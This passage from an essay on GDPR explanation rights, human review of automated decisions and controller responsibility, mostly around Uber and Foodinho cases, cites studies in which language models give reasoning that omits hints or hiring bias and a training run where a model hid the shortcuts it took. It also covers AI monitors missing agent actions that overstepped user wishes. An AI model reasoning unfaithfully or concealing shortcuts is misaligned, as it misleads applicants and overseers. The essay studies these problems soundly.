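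The ruling has disappointed some of the people who most wanted it. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that the ruling grants a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. Because the Court considers formulas too technical, the company decides what the explanation includes and has an incentive to make it reassuring. Sending disputed material to overworked regulators also gives companies an easy way to delay. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, is similarly worried about the balancing exercise and argues that trade secrets should justify a refusal only in exceptional cases.

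Metikoš's slogan is a little unfair, because the words "actually applied" require accuracy and a company that invents reasons is in breach. His real point is about proof. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was true, and the Court's answer did not give her that. She can ask for her data and challenge errors in them, but she needs an authority or a judge to check whether the agency described its method honestly.

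### One fraud score, explained

Samir is an invented driver, and the formula and all the numbers in this example are invented too. Each month the platform's software gives every driver a fraud score:

- 200 × the share of trips that ended in a paid cancellation
- plus 5 for each unexplained detour
- plus 20 if another driver has logged in on the same phone

The software closes any account with a score of 60 or more. No employee looks at it first.

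| Factor | Samir's data | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Paid cancellations | 30 of 150 trips, or 20% | 200 × 0.20 = 40 |
| Detours | 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Shared phone | Yes | 20 |
| Total | | 70 |

Telling Samir that the company "detected irregular activity" gives him nothing he can use. If the company sent him the formula, he could do the calculation himself in this case, though real fraud models are rarely this simple.

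Suppose the company follows the Amsterdam standard and reports aggregate weights. Over all the accounts it closed last year, cancellations supplied 75% of the points, detours 20% and shared phones 5%. These averages would be misleading in Samir's case. Without the shared phone he would have had 50 points and kept his account, but he would conclude from the averages that his cancellations were the problem and that the phone hardly mattered. The average weight of shared phones is low only because few drivers share one.

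The approach the Court of Justice suggested works better here. The company changes one fact at a time and recalculates the score. Without the detours, Samir would have had 60 points, still enough to close the account. With 22 paid cancellations in 150 trips instead of 30, he would have had 59.3 and kept it. So he learns that either the phone or the cancellations made the difference. He has a good answer about the phone, because his brother, who also drives for the platform, borrowed it when his own broke.

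From the figure of 22, the driver can also work out roughly where the limit lies, which Uber wanted to avoid. The company could tell him only about the phone, but it could just as easily tell him only about the cancellations, which he cannot dispute. That is a good reason to let the driver choose which facts to vary, and to have a judge review whatever the company then refuses to disclose.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

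The recruiter in the previous section used a general-purpose language model to score 200 applications and read only the top 20. One applicant, whose score of 71 was too low to be among them, asks why he was not considered.

The recruiter has no factors or weights to give the applicant, because none of the model's parameters stands for "experience" or "gap in employment". She cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that the model is too complex, since the Court ruled that out. She can ask the model, which will write a clear paragraph in a few seconds about limited management experience and a lack of the required certificate. That paragraph is concise, intelligible and easily accessible, as the Court requires, but it is unclear whether it describes what was "actually applied".

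*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It compared their answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the other cases, the models wrote out some other argument for the hinted answer.

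In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, in which they carry the one. It had learned to do sums separately from learning to describe them, and nothing in training had forced its descriptions to match its calculations.

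The study closest to the recruiter's situation is Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), which gave leading commercial and open models CVs along with realistic details about the company and its hiring limits. Interview rates differed by up to 12% depending on the candidate's apparent race or sex, and where there was a bias, it favoured Black and female candidates. The models could infer these traits from indirect signs such as the candidate's college. Their written reasoning gave no indication of the bias, so an applicant who received that reasoning as his explanation would have had no reason to suspect discrimination.

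Other results are more encouraging. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested models for contradictions, such as answering yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and justifying each answer. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, did so on only 0.04%. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) repeated the experiments with hints but made the hints harder to use. When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, that reasoning nearly always appeared.

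Written reasoning seems fairly reliable where the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation. But a model can form an impression of an applicant from a CV without written reasoning, so any reasoning it gives can be an afterthought. These experiments also used models from 2025, and current ones may do better.

They could do worse, though, if companies train them carelessly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but that did not mean that the model took fewer of them, because the share that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

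If judges accept a model's written reasoning as the legally required explanation, employers will want reasoning that reads well and mentions nothing awkward, and vendors can train models to produce it. The explanations would then read better but reveal less about how decisions were made. Their quality may also vary from person to person. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a company could formally meet its duty to explain while its model gives minority groups shorter or more negative explanations than others.

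### Changing the CV and running it again

The recruiter can change one fact and see whether the result changes, as the company did for Samir, so she doesn't have to trust the model's account of itself. Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, but in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they and Chris Russell proposed a way to give people one using this idea. Their example was a loan applicant who learns that the bank would have lent to him if he had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. In 2025, the Court of Justice accepted that this sort of information could be a sufficient explanation.

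The method suits language models because it requires no knowledge of how they work inside. However, the same model can give the same CV different scores, so a single comparison can mislead. In this invented example, the applicant needs 78 points to be among the top 20. The recruiter runs his CV 50 times and gets an average of 71, with a standard deviation of 3. She deletes the line about a year out of work, runs it 50 more times and gets an average of 80. The uncertainty in the difference is about 3 × √(2/50) = 0.6 points, so a gap of nine is much too large to be explained by chance. If she had run each version only once, the uncertainty would have been 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, and she might have mistaken random variation for an effect of the deleted line.

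She can then tell the applicant that he didn't get an interview because of his year out of work. He can reply that he spent the year caring for his father or having chemotherapy. If it was chemotherapy, the case would raise the sensitive-data problem that Article 22 was written to prevent. The model's own paragraph about management experience would have misled him about the reason.

Finding out what would have changed the model's answer requires running it on altered inputs, because asking the model is not reliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne et al., 2025) found that models could usually rewrite an input so that their answer changed, but they changed far more than necessary, which revealed little about what had mattered. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models typically altered too little and gave the same answer as before.

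Tests that vary the data would probably satisfy the Court for a score like this one. The judgment presents varying the data as one way to be sufficiently transparent about profiling, but leaves the national court to decide whether it is enough in the case at hand. *Going beyond computer says no* (2026) fairly criticises the Court for leaving the meaning of "meaningful" open, but that openness has advantages for new technology. A test of the actual model on the actual CV is also better evidence of what was applied than anything the model writes about itself.

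The method has weaknesses. A recruiter who changes one fact at a time can miss two that matter only together, and a CV with 20 separate facts has 190 pairs and over a million possible combinations. Removing the applicant's name does not hide their sex or ethnic background if the model can infer them from a college or a sports club. A test also shows that the career gap lowered the score but not why, so the explanation of the "principles" is incomplete.

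The applicant is better off than CK in one respect, because anyone can pay for access to the commercial model the recruiter used, whereas Dun & Bradstreet kept its formula on its own computers, where nobody else could run it. If the recruiter gives him her prompt, the name and version of the model and the score he needed, he can run the tests himself instead of relying on her choice of facts. This would partly answer Metikoš's objection that people can't check explanations. He can no longer run the tests once the vendor withdraws that version, which may happen within a year or so.

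Metikoš would prefer that companies use models simple enough to explain reliably when a lot is at stake. For CVs, one compromise would be for the recruiter to use the language model only to extract facts, such as five years of experience and a forklift licence, and then score them with a short formula that she wrote. The applicant could see which facts the model had recorded and correct any mistakes. But the recruiter would lose the model's ability to notice things she had not thought of, which was perhaps why she used it.

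Agents make the tests harder. The home insurer's agent in the previous section refused a claim after forty steps, and the insurer can't simply send the customer the log, because the Court does not accept a detailed description of every step as an explanation. A useful explanation would be that the agent classified the leak as gradual because of one photograph, and that the policy covers only sudden leaks. To check this, the insurer could run the claim again without the photograph. But the agent may then ask for a different document or compare different prices, so the two runs may differ in more than the photograph. The insurer would have to repeat the process many times, or restart it from step nine while keeping the earlier steps unchanged, which is possible only if it saved the agent's state at each step.

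### One decision and the whole model

The applicant asked why he scored 71. Even a thorough description of how the vendor trained the model would not explain his score. Model documentation covers such things as the kinds of training data, test results, known weaknesses and intended uses. The vendor writes it before the recruiter has advertised the job, for thousands of customers who will use the model for different purposes.

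An applicant can learn from an individual explanation that a year out of work lowered his score by nine points, but not whether the model does this to everyone or how many women it affects. To find that out, someone has to test the model on many CVs, as Karvonen and Marks did. CK could have received a perfect explanation of her score without learning whether the agency's method predicted well who pays a phone bill.

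In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi also distinguished the general workings of a system from the reasons for a particular decision, and argued that the GDPR gave a right to an explanation only of the former. The Court's answer covers both, which was practical for credit agencies and ride-hailing companies because one company designed the system and knew how it applied to each person. When a recruiter uses a general-purpose model to assess a CV, the vendor knows the model but has never seen the CV, while the recruiter has the CV and the prompt but knows little about the model. The AI Act deals with the two kinds of information separately. Model providers have documentation duties, and Article 86 gives a right to an explanation from the deployer of certain high-risk systems. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, expect courts to face many of the same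 questions under Article 86 as under the GDPR.

Documentation can still help the recruiter explain a decision if it covers the right things, above all how long the vendor will keep the old version of the model available. Without that information, an applicant who complains after six months may find that the system that rejected him no longer exists, so nobody can test what it would have done with a different CV.

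## Human review

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid it by involving a person. An employee might confirm each account closure, answer drivers' complaints or monitor the software. Companies tend to call all three "humans in the loop", but the law treats these roles differently, and the litigation over Uber's account closures depended on what its employees had actually done.

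### Taking part, reviewing and supervising

Foodinho's staff did all three jobs. They took part in decisions when they searched the company's data for misuse and suspended couriers. They reviewed decisions when they checked a new document before lifting an automatic block. Whoever halted the faulty selfie checks in 2022 was supervising a system, which didn't require looking at any individual courier's case.

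*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person a "gate" if the process can't produce a decision without them, and a "switch" if it runs by default and they can step in. A practical way to tell which role a person has is to ask what happens to Marta's account if they do nothing.

| The person's job | If they do nothing | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part in the decision | Her account stays open | A real contribution takes the decision outside Article 22 |
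| Reviews it on request | Her account stays closed | Article 22(3) requires this safeguard where a contract or consent permits the automated decision |
| Supervises the system | The software goes on suspending couriers | Article 14 of the AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, but it doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 |

Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it is, but European regulators require more. Metikoš explains that under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, the intervention must not be merely symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A decision can therefore be "solely automated" even though an employee approved it. The SCHUFA judgment leads to a similar result, since a bank's staff may handle every loan application and still follow the score in almost all cases. According to *Unequal Uncertainty*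 (2025), British statute now also treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can define what counts as meaningful.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions and found that 12 give people a right to request human intervention afterwards. This right helps only people who ask for it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that nearly two in five residents did not know they had the right, according to a survey the Dutch authority (AP) published in April 2026. The review must also involve meaningful human input. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) points out that if it does not, the person can contest the new decision too.

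### The default judgment of February 2021

Abdifatah Abdalla drove for Uber in London until the company accused him of sharing his account and closed it. Two devices had tried to log in within minutes of each other from places far apart. Abdalla denies sharing the account, and Uber gave him no evidence. Uber also reported him to Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport regulator, which revoked his private hire licence a month later. Without a licence he could not work for Uber's competitors Kapten and Bolt either. "I lost all my mini-cabbing," he said in ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021).

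Abdalla was one of six drivers, five British and one Dutch, who sued Uber in Amsterdam with the support of the ADCU and Worker Info Exchange. Uber did not appear, so the district court gave judgment by default on 24 February 2021. It published the ruling on 14 April. The court classed the deactivations as decisions based solely on automated processing and annulled them, according to the UK Human Rights Blog. Uber had a week to reopen the accounts, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000. The drivers' compensation totalled just under €99,000, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*.

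Uber said it had learned of the case only the week before the judgment became public. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had served both the summons and the judgment at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. Uber's spokesperson called the ruling "automatic and not considered", much the same complaint the drivers had made about their dismissals. The spokesperson said the company would apply to have the ruling set aside.

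The ADCU believed this was the first time a court had overturned an automated dismissal. But the ruling is weak authority on human review because Uber did not defend the case. A Dutch court normally grants an undefended claim unless it appears unlawful or unfounded, so the judge did not have to examine what Uber's employees had done.

In Abdalla's British case, the City of London Magistrates' Court ordered TfL on 12 April 2021 to give him his licence back. The court concluded that "no investigation has taken place" and criticised TfL's willingness to accept what Uber sent. TfL said it always asks for the evidence behind a dismissal and reviews it. If the magistrates were right, a public authority with full power to disagree with Uber had simply passed on the result of Uber's software.

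### Uber's risk team in Krakow

Four other drivers had sued over accounts that Uber closed for fraud, and this time the company defended itself. Zwenne (2023), in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*, quotes Uber's description of its process to the Amsterdam District Court. According to Uber, software flagged possible fraud. Depending on how serious the suspected fraud was or how long it had lasted, the driver got a warning or an employee of a specialised risk team investigated. The employees followed internal protocols that listed signs of fraud, and added facts they thought relevant from their own experience. Two employees had to agree to close an account, and a third investigated if they disagreed.

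On 11 March 2021 the court accepted this undisputed account as meaningful human intervention, without asking whether the team worked that way. Two of the four drivers still won access to the data behind their dismissals, because Uber had never told them what it accused them of doing.

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling for three of them. Most importantly, the court required Uber to give detailed reasons for denying that the decisions were solely automated, because Uber held most of the relevant information. The drivers still had to show that the decisions were solely automated, but Uber could no longer rely on a general description of a careful process.

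Uber said that its team, based in Krakow, had investigated each case by hand. The court found no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains. Nor did it have examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver and then decided whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*. It concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". (That translation comes from Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner advised Ekker on the case.)

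The fourth driver lost because the court found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened. Uber's message had described the behaviour that led to the deactivation, and nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account.

### What the interview changed

Uber described one process for all four drivers, with the same software and the same rule that two employees must agree. The rule therefore can't explain the different results. The court had evidence of something a person had done in the fourth case, before the account closed, that could have changed the outcome. Together with the 2018 guidelines, the contrast suggests a test. For the particular decision, the company should be able to show that a person:

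- examined it before it took effect;
- had the authority and competence to decide otherwise;
- considered something besides the software's result;
- left a trace of having done so, such as notes of a conversation.

A company can sometimes meet the third requirement without an interview. Under the guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the software's recommendation and takes other factors into account. An Uber employee would meet the requirement by comparing a suspicious detour with that day's road closures. An interview is easy to prove, though, and gives the company facts it can't get elsewhere. Samir, the invented driver whose brother had borrowed his phone, could have cleared up his fraud score in one call.

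The test also has a weakness. The Court of Appeal judged what Uber could prove about its reviewers, which is not quite the same as how well they worked, so a company could respond with five-minute calls that never change a decision. The AP's draft guidance of March 2025 partly addresses this, as it would require that assessors have real authority to overrule the software and use that authority when they should.

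### The fine of August 2026

On 17 August 2026, in its own case against Uber, the AP fined the company €824,990,000 over decisions that, according to the regulator, no person had looked at. The case arose from the French drivers' complaint, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme had sent to the CNIL in 2020 and added to in 2021. The same complaint had already led to two fines, €10 million in December 2023 for not informing drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States.

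Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud, such as taking a detour to inflate the fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. Low ratings could lead to suspension or permanent removal. The CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the decisions. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that they "should have been looked at first by a human being".

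Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's position that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it has never automated permanent deactivations, and that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reports that Uber also told the Associated Press it had dropped these policies years ago and that drivers can appeal its decisions.

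The AP says computers permanently removed some drivers with low ratings, and Uber says they never did. The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for removal, so it does not show how many drivers lost a weekend's work over a suspected detour, and the AP has not published a total. Uber's complaint that the fine is disproportionate is also hard to assess from the number of drivers, because regulators set fines by reference to turnover. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, a little under half the maximum.

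Uber's point about brief suspensions is a stronger legal argument, because a court has accepted it before. In the 2021 case, the District Court also considered the automatic block that followed a fraud signal. It understood that a driver regained access after contacting an Uber employee. It held that a block without lasting effects was not significant enough for Article 22, but the AP has now decided the opposite.

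The AP's view seems better. In the same month of 2021, the same court held that an automatic deduction by Ola affected a driver significantly. A driver who does 12 rides a day at €14 each and is blocked from Friday morning until Monday morning loses 3 × 12 × 14 = €504, probably more than a deduction for one invalid ride. A court that looks only at drivers' contractual rights could still distinguish the cases, but one that follows the Court of Appeal and looks at income would find it difficult. If the AP wins, a quick review on request will not excuse a company for suspending people first, unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 permits the automated suspension.

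### How well people check software

Experimental evidence gives reason to doubt that adding a reviewer is enough. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

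Uber's requirement that two employees agree may not prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight alone or in pairs. Pairs were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the automated aid and to miss a problem it had not reported. Training people about this bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

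People don't always favour a computer's advice over a person's. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. The same was true of a sample of 1,345 civil servants, but the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had helped authorities to treat families unfairly, had recently given officials a reason to be wary of algorithms. The comparison also leaves open whether people trust both experts and algorithms too much.

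A person can even make the results worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the system, and to worsen them when the system was better. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) raised the legal side of this problem: if a company uses software because it expects the software to outperform people, it is hard to say what a meaningful human contribution would be.

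The Uber case suggests that a human reviewer should contribute information the software lacks. An employee in Krakow who looks at the same trip data as the software has little to add and may do worse, but the employee can call the driver, which the software of 2018 could not do. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment mostly had to judge the same image that the AI had supposedly judged, and reviewers are least useful in that situation.

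### Approving what an agent does

AI agents have made this kind of review an everyday task. Claude Code, for example, needs the programmer's permission before it runs certain commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these permission requests.

That number does not prove that users are careless. If 93% of an agent's requests are harmless, a careful programmer would approve 93% of them. Finding out whether users are careless requires comparing how often they approve good requests and bad ones, as Dratsch did with the mammograms. Anthropic did think that people stop paying close attention after approving many requests, and it offered a mode in which a separate AI model checks actions instead. In its tests, that model missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic has a commercial interest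 in agents that interrupt people less, but publishing the 17% figure probably did not serve that interest.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's use of an AI agent changes with experience. New users let all actions be approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with hundreds of sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had largely moved from approving each action beforehand to stepping in while the agent worked. That may well be sensible for a programmer working on her own files. In a company where the agent decides about other people, the same change of habit could turn decisions in which a person took part into solely automated ones, without any change to the software.

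### The arithmetic of reviewing every action

The home insurer's agent handles each water damage claim in forty steps. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and refuses 200 of them, and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day. Suppose also that 0.8% of the agent's actions are irreversible. Anthropic found this share among the actions of agents that customers had built on its models, using another model to classify the actions. About half of that activity was software engineering, so an insurer's share could be quite different.

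| What a person checks | Items a day | Time for each | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 40,000 | 30 seconds | 333 | 56 |
| Irreversible actions | 320 | 5 minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Refusals | 200 | 15 minutes | 50 | 9 |

At 30 seconds each, reviewing all 40 actions in a claim takes 20 minutes. A claims handler might need about that long to settle a simple claim without an agent, so the insurer would save little. The work would also be very dull. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer would see one about every 8.3 hours, or less than one per working day, and should approve all the others.

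It would be better to have people review refusals. Fifteen minutes is enough to look at the photograph and telephone the customer, so the reviewer could pass the test from the Uber case. But under the error rate assumed earlier, in which each of the forty steps wrongly flags 0.5% of valid claims, about 180 of the 200 refusals could be mistakes. If the reviewers did as well as the most experienced radiologists did when given wrong suggestions, they would correct about 82 of them and leave 98 customers unpaid. Claims differ from mammograms, and a phone call should help, but the insurer would do better to repair step nine than to hire more reviewers.

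### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act deals with the third job, supervision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

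Article 14 of the AI Act does not oblige anyone to look at a particular driver's case. Suppose Uber's old fraud software had come with a clear dashboard, a well-trained supervisor and a stop button, but had still suspended drivers automatically. It might have complied with Article 14, yet each suspension could still have broken Article 22 of the GDPR. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the SCHUFA judgment, arguing that the AI Act regulates how the provider and the deployer set up the system. A decision may therefore remain automated even if both have met every requirement of Article 14 and the people overseeing the system know about automation bias. Skitka's experiment is another reason not to rely on awareness, since training left half of the problem untouched.

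The Act does require individual review in one case. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. This resembles Uber's rule that two employees must agree, but separate checks could make it more effective, because a second reviewer who has already seen the first one's answer can simply agree with it. The EU's Platform Work Directive has its own rules on human review for platform work.

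Article 14 applies to AI agents only if they count as high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants probably counts, while the insurer's agent probably doesn't, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not home claims. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models include no equivalent of Article 14. The Act's rules for the listed high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027.

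Even where Article 14 applies, a stop button is of limited use against an agent. By the time somebody presses it at step thirty, the agent may have already paid the plumber and written to the customer. Baum and Laux note that watching and correcting agents may not be enough, given their speed, opacity and scale. They think people can still exercise control in advance by setting limits on what the agent may do and revising them in light of the results. The insurer could cap payments at €500, for instance, or restrict the agent to a list of addresses it may write to. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that, in the company's internal use, fixed limits on the files and websites that Claude Code could reach reduced requests for permission by 84%.

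Setting limits in advance is useful but does not count as human review. Uber's employees had also decided beforehand what should count as a suspicious detour or a low rating, and the regulators still found that no person had intervened in the decisions.

### Which actions need a person

An obvious rule is that a person should check an agent's actions when they are irreversible or affect outsiders, and leave the rest to limits and spot checks. This would have caught the agent that deleted the baker's order database, since the deletion was irreversible and affected outsiders. It also keeps reviews few enough for people to do properly.

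The rule needs care, because an action the company can reverse may still cause the affected person a lasting loss. Uber could reopen an account in seconds, but it could not restore the Friday evening the driver had lost. Once Uber had reported Abdalla to TfL, it could not undo the consequences alone, and he needed a magistrates' court to get his licence back. A company should therefore ask what the affected person would lose before the action could be reversed, and who else would act on it in the meantime. By that standard, a message to a regulator or a credit agency deserves more attention than most payments.

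Outsiders are a broader category than it sounds, since nearly everything the insurer's agent does affects a customer. Reviewing every request for a photograph would be pointless. But when the agent asks a customer for a fourth document, it is a good time for an employee to read the file, because the request may amount to an unstated refusal.

The agent should not decide which of its own actions need human approval, because a mistake in its judgment would also remove the check on that mistake. The company can instead sort actions by the tool the agent uses. Reading a policy needs no approval, while deleting files, paying someone or writing to a public authority does. Under this rule, the classification of the leak at step nine would not need approval, because it is only a note in a file. The insurer therefore also needs the review of refusals, and the reviewer should see the original photograph,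 not just the agent's summary.

### Blaming the reviewer

A serious objection is that formal review protects companies better than it protects the people they make decisions about. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person left with that responsibility to the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash.

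In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path, and Uber had switched off the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own system drove. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. American accident investigators criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

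Vasquez had a real duty to watch the road, so blaming Vasquez was not pure scapegoating. But the job required watching for hours while nothing happened and then reacting within seconds, which is among the hardest kinds of supervision to do well. Someone who approves an agent's actions every 30 seconds and sees one harmful request a day is in a similar position.

So far, data protection law has mostly prevented companies from shifting blame in this way. The duty stays with the company even when an employee signs off on a decision. When Foodinho said human error caused the message sent to the dead rider Sebastian Galassi, the Garante blamed the way the company had set up the system. The Court of Appeal held Uber responsible for failing to show that the employees in Krakow had reviewed anything, rather than criticising them for reviewing badly.

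The objection still applies inside the company, where an employer can discipline a reviewer for approving a bad decision that she had 20 seconds to consider. Records of how many cases she had to handle and how often reviewers overruled the software would give some protection. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* offers a better one. It demands that, before an agency relies on people to do the checking, it produce evidence that they can. The insurer could test this cheaply by slipping 50 refusals that it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they reverse. If they reverse five, the insurer learns that it has no effective review before a customer or court has to point it out.

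## Who is responsible for the system

A regulator has to know which company must provide a competent reviewer before it can demand one. This was fairly easy in the platform cases, because one corporate group designed the app, set the rules, held the data, closed the accounts and paid the fine. Uber and its drivers did not dispute whose software it was, though they argued for years about whether it had dismissed the drivers.

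The GDPR puts most duties on the controller. A processor, such as a payroll bureau, handles data only on a controller's instructions. Companies that make the controller's decisions together are joint controllers, and a worker can exercise her rights against any of them. Applying these labels caused some trouble even within a single corporate group.

### Foodinho and its Spanish parent

Foodinho's Spanish parent, GlovoApp23, ran the platform and supplied it as a standard tool to every company in the group. But an October 2019 franchise agreement made Foodinho the controller of Italian riders' data and GlovoApp23 its processor, so formally the parent acted on its subsidiary's instructions.

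The inspections showed how little Foodinho could change in the system. Employees who disabled an account had to pick a reason from a fixed menu. It had no entry for a rider's death, so when Sebastian Galassi died they filed his account under "other". The menu also offered "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" as grounds for blocking a courier. Foodinho said it used neither in Italy, and told the Garante in March 2023 that it had asked its parent company to switch them off. It reported their removal on 29 February 2024.

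Foodinho argued that the Garante had no competence because GlovoApp23 determined how the platform worked. The Garante replied that Foodinho had signed the riders' contracts, issued their accounts and named itself as controller in its privacy notice. Italy's Court of Cassation had already applied much the same reasoning to the first fine. A company that manages people with somebody else's software is therefore responsible for how it treats them, even if it cannot change the software.

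### Uber's two companies

The Dutch authority, the AP, paid less attention to contracts. Its first case against Uber concerned a data breach in 2016 that affected more than 57 million people. Under an agreement from March of that year, Uber B.V. in Amsterdam was the controller for data from outside the United States, and its American parent, Uber Technologies, was only a processor. The law firm AKD's *The Dutch Data Protection Authority has imposed a penalty on Uber* (2019) explains why the authority treated them as joint controllers anyway, under the Dutch law that preceded the GDPR:

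- the two companies had drafted the privacy statement together;
- the parent set the security policy for the whole group;
- the parent decided how to store the data without consulting Amsterdam;
- the parent had developed the app, licensed it to Uber B.V. and ran its updates.

Uber had resisted the joint-controller label, but its data-sharing agreement later defined both companies as joint controllers, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Uber to appeal Dutch DPA fine of €290m on data transfers*. In 2021 it dropped the standard contractual clauses that had protected drivers' data sent to the United States, reasoning that joint controllers do not "transfer" data to each other. The AP thought this would circumvent the GDPR's protection and fined the two companies €290 million, as the Library of Congress's *Netherlands* (2024) reports. The August 2026 fine for automated deactivations also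 applies to both companies.

GlovoApp23 also looks like a joint controller under the Dutch criteria. It owned and ran the platform, signed the data processing agreements with suppliers such as Braze, and assessed the risks of sending riders' data abroad. The Garante did not need to make that finding because it could act against Foodinho directly, and finding that the parent shared control might have strengthened the company's argument that the case belonged in Spain. The Dutch approach is the better guide for AI supply chains because it examines what each company decides rather than what the contract calls it.

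### The chain behind an agent

Suppose Marta leaves Glovo for a small delivery firm in Florence. The firm rents a dispatch agent from a software company, which built it on a general-purpose model from a third company. The agent gets riders' positions from a mapping service. A dispatcher at the firm tells it what to do. (All these companies are invented.)

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | GDPR | AI Act |
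|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained and tested the model | The model, for all customers | Controller for training; usually a processor for customers' data | Article 53: documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model |
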